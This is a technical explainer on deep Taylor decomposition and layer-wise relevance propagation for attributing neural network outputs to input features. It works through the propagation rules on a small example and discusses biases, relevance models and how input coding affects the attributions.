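# Deep Taylor decomposition: attributing a model's output to its input features, and the limits with many or transformed inputs

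## What it means to attribute an output to input features

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the network's output, such as a score for whether a photograph contains a cat, and passes it back through the network layer by layer until every input feature has a share of it. An input feature is one number that goes into the model, such as the brightness of a pixel or a patient's pulse in one hour. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced DTD in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* to explain image classifiers, and described it as applicable to time series and any other input a neural network can process.

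People often say that DTD fails when the input features are very numerous, or when a trained model rather than a person has produced them. This may mean that the computation itself fails, that the shares of the output it assigns to the features no longer match what the model does, that the shares change when someone merely recodes the inputs, or that the shares are right but nobody can interpret them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and telling them apart first requires knowing what an attribution is.

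### Networks, scores and linear models

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons, each of which performs a small calculation. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the sum through a fixed function. In the notation of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, neuron j computes

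zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ  and then  xⱼ = g(zⱼ),

where xᵢ is the output of neuron i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ the weight between the two neurons and bⱼ the bias. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases. Explanation methods of the kind discussed here come afterwards and leave the trained network as it is.

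The last layer outputs a score, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* as the amount of evidence for or against a class. In a medical setting, the inputs might be clinical parameters measured on a patient, and the score would be the evidence for some condition. Many programmers call this score a logit, but Samek and colleagues reserve that word for the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). The difference matters when there are several classes. In one of their photographs, which shows a passenger car near a locomotive, both objects contribute to the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive counts as evidence against that class when the log-odds are explained instead.

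A linear model's output can be attributed to its input features without a special method. The output is f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, and feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk, gives this transparency as one of the main reasons why linear models are so widespread in the sciences. Even for a linear model, though, attribution can mean two different things. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) model an investor's capital after ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds 1.05 dollars to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and 10 dollars if it goes into the second. But if the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000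 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes the effect of small changes, and global if it measures a feature's effect against a baseline, which here is investing nothing.

The bias does not belong to any feature. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues divide it evenly among the features, but this is a convention rather than a finding about the model.

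The simple products no longer suffice for a ReLU network, because the weights that affect the output depend on which neurons are active. The network is piecewise linear. It behaves like a single linear model within a linear region, which is a connected set of inputs with the same gradient, and switches to a different linear model when the input crosses into a neighboring region.

### Conservation, positivity and consistency

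An attribution assigns each input feature a number, called its relevance, for how much it contributed to one output. Montavon and colleagues define the properties they want in an attribution for a function f that is never negative and is zero when the object it detects is absent. An attribution is conservative if the relevances add up to the output, Σᵢ Rᵢ(x) = f(x), for every input x. It is positive if no relevance is below zero, and consistent if it is both conservative and positive. When f(x) = 0, a consistent attribution must give every feature zero relevance, because there are no negative relevances to cancel positive ones.

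Positivity is a strong assumption because it doesn't allow features to count against the prediction. A normal temperature, for example, would ordinarily be evidence against an infection, and a doctor might want to see that. Bach and colleagues allow negative relevance to represent such evidence. Ancona and colleagues left DTD out of their comparison because they found that the positivity assumption did not hold for the image and text tasks they studied.

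Even together, these properties do not determine a unique attribution. Montavon and colleagues point out that one could give each of d pixels the same share, f(x)/d, whatever the image shows, or give everything to the first pixel. Both schemes are consistent but useless. Bach and colleagues describe a subtler case for linear models, in which each feature's share of the output is proportional to the absolute size of its term. The shares sum to the output, but every feature appears to support the prediction, including those that lowered the score. A method could therefore pass every conservation check on a model with ten thousand input features and still be worthless as an explanation. Montavon and colleagues concluded that nobody can list all the properties a meaningful attribution should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest.

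### Expanding the whole function at a root point

One such algorithm is the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by a straight-line approximation built from its slope at a reference point. For the reference, Montavon and colleagues take a root point x̃, an input at which the function is zero:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃] · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε.

The first term vanishes because x̃ is a root. Each summand is the relevance Rᵢ of one feature, and ε contains the terms of second order and higher. A feature therefore receives a large relevance only if its value differs from its value at x̃ and the output is sensitive to it at x̃. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred, so that the two differ only in the building and the trees and sky receive no relevance.

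This works well enough for small models. Samek and colleagues apply the formula to a two-layer network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with a low predicted strength, the formula attributes the prediction to too little cement and a low age, partly offset by a large quantity of blast furnace slag.

Finding the root is the first difficulty with a deep network, because there is generally no formula for it. Montavon and colleagues prefer the root nearest to x, the input ξ that minimises ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0, because for a smooth function the relevances at that point cannot be negative. Searching for this root requires evaluating the network and its gradient repeatedly for each prediction being explained. The search is also non-convex, so it can end in a poor solution or in none.

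Even when the search finds a root, that root may be useless. Bach and colleagues note that a search close to x can lead to an image that looks the same to a person, and the difference between two such images explains nothing. Following a straight line from x to the nearest example of another class may instead lead to a root unlike any real image. Samek and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the number of inputs. The image network VGG-16 takes 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and many tiny changes spread over them can add up to a large change in the output. Depth adds to the problem, because the gradient of a deep ReLU network can vary like white noise from one input to the next. A large number of features therefore makes it difficult to use a Taylor expansion of the whole function, but DTD does not necessarily have the same difficulty, since it replaces the single search with many small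 expansions whose root points are easier to find.

The last problem is that relevance can end up in the higher-order terms, ε, instead of being assigned to features. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (3, 2), where the output is 6. The formula gives all 6 to the first feature if the root point is (0, 2), and all 6 to the second if it is (3, 0). If the root point is (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so neither feature gets any relevance and the whole output is in the second-order term. That term depends on both features together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. Montavon and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in a small network for handwritten digits, where expanding at the nearest root lost a large fraction of the relevance.

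### Two simpler alternatives

Sensitivity analysis avoids the search by using the gradient at the input. A common version scores each feature by its squared partial derivative, Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)². These scores are never negative, but they add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. In the investment example, sensitivity analysis favours the second investment.

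Gradient × input multiplies the output's slope with respect to each feature by the feature's value, Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model, each relevance is the feature's weight times its value. The estimate is also exact for a ReLU network without biases. In such a network, shrinking all the inputs toward zero by the same factor shrinks the output by that factor and keeps x in the same linear region. The higher-order terms are therefore zero, and the relevances add up to f(x).

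Most networks have biases, which can stop the attributions from summing to the output. For f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) at x = 1, the output is 1, but gradient × input gives 2 because it leaves out the bias of −1. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), the treatment of biases has been central to maintaining conservation.

Saturation causes a different error. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, repeat a well-known example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for an output of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues found a practical case in genetics when they trained a network to identify DNA sequences that contain both the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the example they show, gradient × input missed GATA.

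Cui and Fan trace such errors to the lack of a stated baseline, which a Taylor expansion always has. This is a little unfair to the earlier work, since Shrikumar and colleagues had named zero as the baseline ten years before. But zero is not always a sensible baseline. In an image it usually means black, and for a patient's pulse it is not a neutral value.

### Where the method came from

The idea of splitting a difference into one term per variable is older than deep learning. In 1973 the economist Ronald Oaxaca published a way of analysing wage gaps, which Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, set out in detail. One fits a separate linear model of (usually log) earnings for each of two groups, M and F, and writes the gap between their average earnings as

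x̄_F · (β_M − β_F) + β_M · (x̄_M − x̄_F),

where x̄ stands for a group's average characteristics, such as years of schooling, and β for the fitted coefficients. The first part would remain if both groups had the same characteristics, and economists use it as a measure of discrimination. The second part is a sum of coefficients times differences, the same form as the Taylor relevances above.

In *The Taylor Decomposition*, Bazen and Joutard (2013) showed that Oaxaca's formula is a first-order Taylor expansion. They extended it to nonlinear models, but the extension leaves a remainder that is almost never zero. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016) removed the remainder by averaging the slope along the straight line between the two groups' means. Integrated gradients, an alternative to DTD in machine learning, uses the same formula with a baseline input and the actual input in place of the two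 means.

Bach and colleagues applied Taylor decomposition to image classifiers and also proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance down from layer to layer using local rules. They required the total relevance to stay the same at every layer, but many rules meet that requirement. Montavon and colleagues considered the choice among these rules mainly heuristic, and proposed deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which uses a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron, to provide the missing theory. The rules they derived resembled two of the earlier ones, but the derivation fixed settings that people had previously picked by hand.

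The two 2015 papers share most of their authors, so the theory came from people who already had the rules. Its agreement with those rules is therefore weaker evidence than an independent derivation would have been. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), whose authors again include Montavon and Müller, still presents LRP as mathematically justified by first-order DTD.

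### Raw, transformed, learned and discovered features

To interpret an attribution, a reader needs to know what the input features represent, although the formulas do not depend on this. It is useful to distinguish four kinds of feature.

A raw feature is a measurement as the instrument recorded it, such as a pulse of 92 beats per minute at three in the afternoon. One clinical parameter can supply many input features, since a pulse taken every hour for a day makes 24 of them. (The hospital early warning system that often comes up in this debate used 33 clinical parameters.)

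A transformed feature is produced by a fixed, reproducible step, such as shifting, rescaling, sorting into bins or a Fourier transform. If the average pulse on a ward is 80 and the standard deviation is 15, a pulse of 92 becomes 0.8. This rescaling preserves the information but can change the attribution. Suppose a linear risk score is 0.1 times the pulse minus 7, which gives 2.2 for this patient. Multiplying the weight by the input attributes 9.2 to the pulse. With the rescaled pulse, the same score is 1.5 times 0.8 plus 1, which is still 2.2, but the attribution is now 1.2. The attributions differ because the first is measured relative to a pulse of zero and the second relative to the average pulse.

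A learned feature is one produced by a trained model. For example, a language model might turn a doctor's note into several hundred numbers, called an embedding, which a second model uses to predict whether the patient will return to hospital. Each number is an input feature of the second model and can receive relevance like any other, but none of them has to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. Montavon, Samek and Müller count word embeddings among the domains that people cannot interpret, unlike images and text.

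A discovered feature is a learned feature that an algorithm found without human labels, so someone has to work out its meaning afterwards. For example, an algorithm might sort the inner activity of a chest X-ray network into recurring patterns. Doctors might then look through the images that produce one pattern and find that they all show a chest drain. Until someone does this, a doctor can learn very little from a large relevance for the pattern, even if the value is correct.

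Features can be unfamiliar outside machine learning too. In their example about concrete, Samek and colleagues note that everyone understands "cement" and "water", while "blast furnace slag" may mean something only to a specialist. Large numbers of features are easier to handle, as long as the attribution is conservative, because relevances can then be summed over groups without changing the total. Image researchers routinely sum the red, green and blue relevances of a pixel. The relevances of the 24 hourly pulse values could likewise be summed into one figure for the day's pulse, but summing over the dimensions of an embedding gives only the relevance of the note as a whole.

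## How relevance is passed from the output back to the inputs

DTD sets the output neuron's relevance equal to its value, then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons or input features just below it. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where all the current that flows into a node also flows out. How a neuron divides its relevance depends on the root point of its Taylor expansion, and each way of choosing the root point gives a different propagation rule.

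Montavon and colleagues first derived the rules for a small network in which one layer of ReLU neurons feeds a sum. Suppose such a network has two input features, x₁ and x₂, which might be two symptoms that a nurse rates from 0 to 4. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the two hidden neurons are

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) = max(0, 2 + 2) = 4

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) = max(0, 3 − 2) = 1

and the output is h₁ + h₂ = 5. The feature x₁ raises both hidden neurons, while x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂. Much of the disagreement among the rules is about what to do with this negative effect.

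### From the output to the hidden neurons

The output starts with a relevance of 5. Dividing it between h₁ and h₂ requires a root of the sum, which is a pair of values that add up to zero. Many pairs do. With (2, −2), for example, h₁ would receive 4 − 2 = 2 and h₂ would receive 1 − (−2) = 3. But Montavon and colleagues allow only roots that the hidden layer could produce, and a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so the only allowed root is (0, 0). The slope of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1, so h₁ receives 1 × (4 − 0) = 4 and h₂ receives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. In a network of this kind, each hidden neuron's relevance is its own output.

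### Expanding each hidden neuron at its own root

Since the relevance of hidden neuron j equals its output, it is a known function of the inputs:

Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ).

A neuron that is off has no relevance to pass on. For a neuron that is on, the roots are the points where Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ falls to zero. With two inputs these points form a line, which is 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 for h₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ = 0 for h₂. No search is necessary. One starts at the actual input x, moves in some direction v and stops at the line. The distance follows from simple algebra: the root x̃ satisfies xᵢ − x̃ᵢ = t·vᵢ, with t = Rⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ. Multiplying this difference by the slope wᵢⱼ gives the relevance that feature i receives from neuron j,

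Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₘ vₘwₘⱼ,

where m runs over all the inputs of the neuron. The total relevance of feature i is the sum of what it receives from all the hidden neurons.

The fractions at each neuron add up to 1 for any direction, so every rule of this form is conservative. No relevance is lost to higher-order terms either, because an active ReLU neuron is exactly linear between x and the line. The function has a kink on the line, so it has no single slope there. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, explain that DTD uses the slope from the active side. They add that a single neuron could validly be expanded at any point on that side. The advantage of a root is that the neuron's value there is zero, so all of its relevance goes to the inputs.

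Each neuron has its own root, so the attribution generally compares the patient with several reference patients, one for each active hidden neuron, rather than with a single healthy or average one. Separate roots make the calculation easy, but they also make it harder to explain what a relevance of 3 means.

### The w² rule: inputs without limits

If the inputs can be any real numbers, Montavon and colleagues choose the root nearest to x. The shortest path to the line runs in the direction of the neuron's weights, so vᵢ = wᵢⱼ, and the general formula becomes the w² rule:

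Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · wᵢⱼ² / Σₘ wₘⱼ².

The weights of h₁ are 2 and 1, with squares 4 and 1, so h₁ passes 4/5 of its relevance of 4 to x₁ and 1/5 to x₂, or 3.2 and 0.8. The weights of h₂ are 3 and −1, with squares 9 and 1, so h₂ passes 0.9 of its relevance of 1 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂. x₁ therefore receives 3.2 + 0.9 = 4.1, and x₂ receives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

Calculating from the root gives the same answer. The nearest root of h₁ is (−0.6, 1.2), which differs from the actual input by 1.6 and 0.8. Multiplying these differences by the weights 2 and 1 gives 3.2 and 0.8.

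Under the w² rule, a neuron splits its relevance according to its weights alone, so h₁ passes four fifths of its relevance to x₁ for every patient. The patient's values affect the result only through the relevance each neuron receives from above, which is the amount it has to split. Montavon and colleagues note that the rule resembles older measures of variable importance based on the absolute size of the weights, and that the incoming relevance makes it an explanation of a single prediction.

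The w² rule can give odd results. For a patient with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is off, so the whole output of 3 comes from x₂, yet the rule gives 2.4 to x₁ and only 0.6 to x₂. The arithmetic is correct, because the nearest root is (−1.2, 2.4) and x₁ is 1.2 higher than it is at that root, but a nurse cannot give a rating of −1.2. The w² rule suits inputs for which zero is a value like any other, not inputs for which zero means that something is absent.

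### The z+ rule: inputs that are never negative

When the inputs cannot be negative, the root should not be negative either. The z+ rule looks for it on the straight path from x to the point where every feature with a positive weight is zero and the other features keep their values. At the far end of this path nothing excites the neuron, so it is off, and it must have reached zero somewhere along the way. The direction is vᵢ = xᵢ for features with positive weights and vᵢ = 0 for the others. Writing wᵢⱼ⁺ for the positive part of a weight, max(0, wᵢⱼ), the rule is

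Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₘ xₘwₘⱼ⁺.

Both features excite h₁ and contribute equally to it (2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2), so its relevance of 4 splits into 2 and 2. Only x₁ excites h₂, so x₁ receives all of h₂'s relevance of 1. In total, x₁ receives 2 + 1 = 3 and x₂ receives 2.

The z+ rule, unlike the w² rule, assigns no relevance to a feature whose value is zero. For the patient with ratings of 0 and 3, it assigns the whole output to x₂.

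The z+ rule's weakness is that it ignores inhibition. In the main example, x₂ adds 2 to h₁ and subtracts 2 from h₂. If x₂ fell from 2 to 0, h₁ would drop to 2, h₂ would rise to 3, and the output would still be 5. The rule counts the 2 that x₂ adds but ignores the 2 it subtracts. This omission follows from the positivity requirement.

The z+ root is not always the nearest allowed root. For h₂, the z+ root is (0.67, 2), but the w² root, (0.7, 2.1), is also non-negative and slightly closer. Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to a line because finding the nearest root within a limited range of inputs can be difficult.

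The z+ rule is a special case of the αβ rule, which Bach and colleagues had already proposed. The αβ rule normalizes the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately, multiplies the positive part by α and the negative part by −β, and requires α − β = 1 so that the total relevance stays the same. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₂ would pass 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, reflecting x₂'s inhibitory effect. However, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, list only α = 1 and β = 0 as a case of DTD, so users who want negative relevance from the αβ rule lack DTD's theoretical justification.

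### The zB rule: inputs within bounds

Many inputs have both a lowest possible value lᵢ and a highest possible value uᵢ. The zB rule searches on the path from x to the point where each feature with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each feature with a negative weight is at its upper bound. This is the combination of inputs that suppresses the neuron most. With wᵢⱼ⁻ for the negative part of a weight, min(0, wᵢⱼ), the rule is

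Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · qᵢⱼ / Σₘ qₘⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻.

The bounds in the example are 0 and 4. For h₁, q is 2 for both inputs, as under z+, so its relevance again splits into 2 and 2. For h₂, q is 3 for x₁ and −2 + 4 = 2 for x₂, so its relevance of 1 splits into 3/5 and 2/5. In total, x₁ receives 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and x₂ receives 2 + 0.4 = 2.4.

The feature x₂ receives positive relevance from h₂ even though it inhibits that neuron, because q measures how far a feature is from its most suppressive value. At 2, x₂ lowers h₂ less than it would at 4, and the zB rule counts this difference as a contribution.

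The size of that contribution depends on the upper bound. If the scale ran to 10 instead of 4, q for x₂ would be 8, h₂ would pass 8/11 of its relevance to x₂, and the shares would be about 2.27 and 2.73. The less important symptom would become the more important one, although neither the patient's ratings nor the network had changed. The zB rule therefore needs bounds that describe the inputs accurately. Montavon and colleagues, in their experiments with handwritten digits, coded black as −0.5 and white as 1.5 and used those values as the bounds. The derivation also requires zero to lie within the bounds. If both symptoms ran from 1 to 5, for example, h₁ could never fall below 3 and would have no admissible root.

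*Cost-Sensitive Feature-Value Acquisition Using Feature Relevance* (Kärkkäinen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) used deep Taylor decomposition to decide which missing measurements were worth paying for. It presents the choice between the w², z+ and zB rules as depending on the range of a neuron's inputs.

### LRP-0: the path to the origin

The oldest of the four rules moves from x straight toward the origin, so vᵢ = xᵢ:

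Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₘ xₘwₘⱼ.

The rule that Montavon and colleagues call the z-rule, and most later work calls LRP-0, differs from z+ only in keeping the negative contributions. At h₁, x₁ and x₂ again receive 2 each. At h₂, the contributions are 3 and −2, which add up to the neuron's relevance of 1, so x₁ receives 3 and x₂ receives −2. In total, x₁ receives 2 + 3 = 5 and x₂ receives 2 − 2 = 0.

This agrees with the fact that setting x₂ to zero does not change the output. Gradient × input gives the same result, because as long as both hidden neurons are on, the output is (2x₁ + x₂) + (3x₁ − x₂) = 5x₁, which has a slope of zero in x₂. In their review of explanation methods, Samek and colleagues show that using LRP-0 in every layer is equivalent to gradient × input for any deep ReLU network without biases.

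LRP-0's shares can jump when an input changes only slightly. Suppose x₁ stays at 1 while x₂ rises from just below 3 to just above it. The output remains at about 5. Below 3, both hidden neurons are on and the shares are (5, 0). Above 3, h₂ is off and the shares are about (2, 3). Under the other three rules, the shares do not jump here, because h₂ has almost no relevance left to distribute when it switches off. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues demonstrate the same difference with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs. They regard continuity as a basic requirement, meaning that nearly identical inputs with nearly identical predictions should have nearly identical explanations.

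Samek, Arras and colleagues explain that LRP-0 is noisy because its root point, the origin, is usually far from the actual input. Comparing the input with such a distant point brings in factors that have little to do with that input. They advise using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top layers of a network.

The table shows the root points behind the four attributions.

| Rule | Inputs it suits | Root for h₁ | Root for h₂ | Shares of (x₁, x₂) |
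|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | any real number | (−0.6, 1.2) | (0.7, 2.1) | (4.1, 0.9) |
| z+ | zero or above | (0, 0) | (0.67, 2) | (3, 2) |
| zB | within bounds, here 0 to 4 | (0, 0) | (0.8, 2.4) | (2.6, 2.4) |
| LRP-0 | any range that includes zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |

All four pairs of shares add up to 5, so conservation is not enough to choose between them. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the range of the inputs is not enough either. For symptoms rated from 0 to 4, the roots of z+, zB and LRP-0 are all admissible, but x₂ receives 2, 2.4 or 0 depending on the root. These differences arise with two inputs and two hidden neurons, so they do not require many features.

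Two other rules modify LRP-0. The more recent one, LRP-γ, adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight before splitting the relevance. It is identical to LRP-0 when γ is zero and approaches z+ as γ grows. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₂ are 6 and −2, so x₁ receives 1.5 and x₂ receives −0.5 from that neuron, and the total shares are (3.5, 1.5). LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator of LRP-0. Its reference point lies on the path to the origin but stops short of the root, and the relevance that corresponds to the neuron's remaining value is lost. This loss is deliberate because it suppresses neurons whose inputs nearly cancel out.

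### Biases

The hidden neurons in the example have no biases. Montavon and colleagues require every bias in the network to be zero or negative. This guarantees a root, because the output is then zero when all the inputs are zero. Sixt and Landgraf object that this root may be useless. If h₁ had a bias of −1, it would be off at the origin and its slope there would be zero, so an expansion at the origin would give neither feature any relevance.

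The objection is correct about the origin, but it doesn't apply to the propagation rules for a single layer. Those rules expand at the point on the path where the neuron switches off, and the condition on the biases guarantees that this point exists. With a bias of −1, h₁ would be 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the z+ rule would expand at (0.25, 0.5) and pass 1.5 to each feature. The bias reduces the relevance shared between the features but receives none itself.

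LRP-0 has two versions that treat the bias differently. The formula above leaves the bias out of the denominator, and would also pass 1.5 to each feature. Samek, Arras and colleagues include it, so each feature receives 3 × 2/3 = 2 and the bias receives −1. The features' relevances then add up to 4, although the neuron's output is 3. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, LRP variants differ partly in how they handle biases.

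Positive biases are a more serious problem. If h₁ had a bias of +1, it would be 5 for this patient and 1 for a patient without any symptoms, so it would have no root among non-negative inputs. The plain z+ rule would pass 2.5 to each feature, crediting the features with the 1 that comes from the bias. The rule can also be undefined. A neuron that computes max(0, 3 − x₂) outputs 1 when x₂ is 2, but no feature has a positive weight, so the z+ rule would divide by zero.

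Montavon and colleagues met this problem when they applied DTD to two large pretrained image networks. They treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, which adds max(0, bⱼ) to the denominator. With a bias of +1, h₁ then passes 5 × 2/5 = 2 to each feature and leaves 1 with the bias. For max(0, 3 − x₂), all the relevance goes to the bias. This is sensible, but the relevances of the input features no longer add up to the output, so conservation holds only if one counts the biases too.

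Keeping the biases at or below zero during training avoids the difficulty, and Montavon and colleagues did this with their digit networks. Their tutorial recommends it, partly because negative biases switch more neurons off and so keep the relevance more focused. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that is already trained.

### Deeper networks and the relevance model

In the one-layer network, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its output, but in a deep network it also depends on everything in the layers above. A neuron that responds to fur may be strongly active in a photograph of a cat on a rug, but its relevance depends on whether the higher layers used it to recognise the cat. The exact function that connects this relevance to the activations below is too complicated to expand, so DTD replaces it with a simpler function, called a relevance model, which has the same form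 as the one-layer network. Montavon and colleagues proposed two such models.

The min-max relevance model is a small network trained to predict relevance. For a neuron k that sums or pools several others, it computes

yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢŵᵢⱼ + aⱼ) and R̂ₖ = Σⱼ yⱼ,

where the weights ŵᵢⱼ belong to the relevance model and not to the network under study. The term aⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗŵₗⱼ + dⱼ) brings in the relevances Rₗ from the layer above. Because of the minimum it can never be positive, so it satisfies the condition on biases automatically. Its purpose is to inhibit. If nothing in the higher layers corresponds to the feature that unit j detects, aⱼ is strongly negative and keeps the unit off, however strong the signal from below. Training adjusts all the weights, along with the constants dⱼ, to make the mean squared difference between R̂ₖ and the true relevance Rₖ as small as possible. After that,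 one can apply the w², z+ or zB rule exactly as in the one-layer network.

This takes a good deal of extra work, because someone has to train additional models on a dataset before explaining anything. The training problem is also non-convex, so two runs can produce different explanations. Relevance is only approximately conserved, because the inputs receive shares of the predicted relevance R̂ₖ rather than the actual relevance Rₖ.

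Montavon and colleagues also wanted to explain networks that had taken weeks or months to train without having to train a second set of models. Their training-free relevance model relies on a property of the z+ rule. If the layer above has used z+ to pass its relevance down, the relevance of neuron k is

Rₖ = Σₗ Rₗ · xₖwₖₗ⁺ / Σₘ xₘwₘₗ⁺ = xₖcₖ.

Factoring the neuron's activation xₖ out of the sum leaves a top-down factor cₖ, the amount of relevance per unit of activation. The training-free model treats this factor as a constant, so the neuron's relevance has the form of a ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by cₖ. Multiplying by a positive constant does not change where the neuron is zero, so the same root points are available, and cₖ cancels out of the formula for each input's share of the relevance.

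Suppose h₁ and h₂ belonged to a deeper network whose upper layers had given them relevances of 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 1. The factors would be 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/1 = 3, and the two relevance neurons would be

R₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂) = 2 and R₂ = max(0, 9x₁ − 3x₂) = 3.

Under z+, h₁ would still split its relevance equally, now into 1 and 1, and h₂ would still pass all of its relevance to x₁, so the shares would be (4, 1).

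The argument for a constant factor is that a neuron's activation affects its own factor only indirectly. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues say that two nested sums dilute this influence, one over the neurons in the layer above and one over the neurons that feed each of them. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue by induction. The factor is exactly 1 at the output, and if it is nearly constant in one layer, it should be nearly constant in the next layer down. This is an approximation, and Sixt and Landgraf dispute that it holds beyond a single linear region.

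### Why the hidden layers use z+

The training-free model works only if every hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive factor. Of the four rules, only z+ guarantees this.

The w² rule ignores activations when it splits relevance, so it can give relevance to an inactive neuron. For the patient with ratings of 0 and 3, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0. The w² rule would give each of them 1.5 if applied to the sum at the top, where both weights are 1. No factor multiplied by zero gives 1.5, so h₂ has no relevance neuron and its relevance cannot be passed further down. The zB rule has the same problem, since it can give relevance to an inactive neuron because that neuron is not inhibiting the one above. It also needs an upper bound, which the output of a ReLU neuron does not have. LRP-0 keeps the activation as a factor, but the other factor can be negative, so the relevance can be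 negative too.

The relevances of the inputs do not have to take any special form, because they are not passed back any further. Montavon and colleagues therefore use z+ in all the layers except the first, and choose the rule for the first layer according to the inputs, such as zB for pixels or w² for values without limits. Most of a deep Taylor decomposition thus works the same way whether the input features are pixels, laboratory values or the dimensions of an embedding. Only the last step depends on what kind of numbers they are, and in that step the way the inputs are coded can also change their shares of the relevance.

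Later work relaxed the restriction by giving up strict positivity. Samek, Arras and colleagues extend the constant-factor argument to LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ, and recommend different rules at different depths. Many explanations that people describe as LRP with a deep Taylor foundation mix rules this way, whereas the original method uses z+ throughout.

### Special layers, cost and spreading

Some layers in practical networks do not fit the derivation. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of its input activations. Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation, while DTD divides it in proportion to the activations. If h₁ and h₂ fed a max-pooling neuron instead of a sum, its output would be 4. Under the first rule h₁ would receive all 4, and under DTD h₁ would receive 3.2 and h₂ 0.8. The proportional rule keeps relevance from jumping from one neuron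 to another when their activations are nearly equal, though it assigns relevance to a neuron whose value the layer discarded. Montavon and colleagues skipped layers that normalise activations when passing relevance back. Batch normalisation needs no separate rule, because after training one can merge it into the weights of a neighbouring layer.

For the z+ rule, Montavon and colleagues reduce the computation for each layer to four steps: add up the positive contributions to each upper neuron, divide the neuron's relevance by that sum, send the result back through the positive weights, and multiply by the activations below. The two steps that involve the weights are matrix multiplications, which standard neural network software performs efficiently. Samek and colleagues measured LRP on two image networks and found that it took only about three times as long as computing the prediction. More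 input features make the first layer's matrices larger, but they do not make the roots harder to find, because every root has a formula, and nothing in the derivation would make the calculation fail at 34 input features or at 50,000.

A large number of connections can still make the result less useful. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues report that LRP tends to lose selectivity in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from all the neurons below, because it spreads the relevance over too many of them. They recommend using few such layers. In a typical image network, a neuron in the first layer receives only a small patch of pixels and can spread its relevance only over that patch, however large the image is. In a network for patient data, each neuron in the first layer often receives every input feature. Under the z+ rule, a neuron that a thousand features excite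 equally would pass a thousandth of its relevance to each.

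## What mathematical analysis shows about the method

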